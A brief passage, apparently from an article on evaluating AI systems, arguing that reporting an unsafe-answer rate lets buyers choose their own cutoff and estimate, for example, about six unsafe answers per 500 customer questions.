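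This is much less catchy, but a buyer who considers 2 per cent too lenient can now apply a different cutoff. A shop whose customers ask 500 such questions a month can also estimate that about six of the answers will be unsafe, if those questions resemble the ones in the test.
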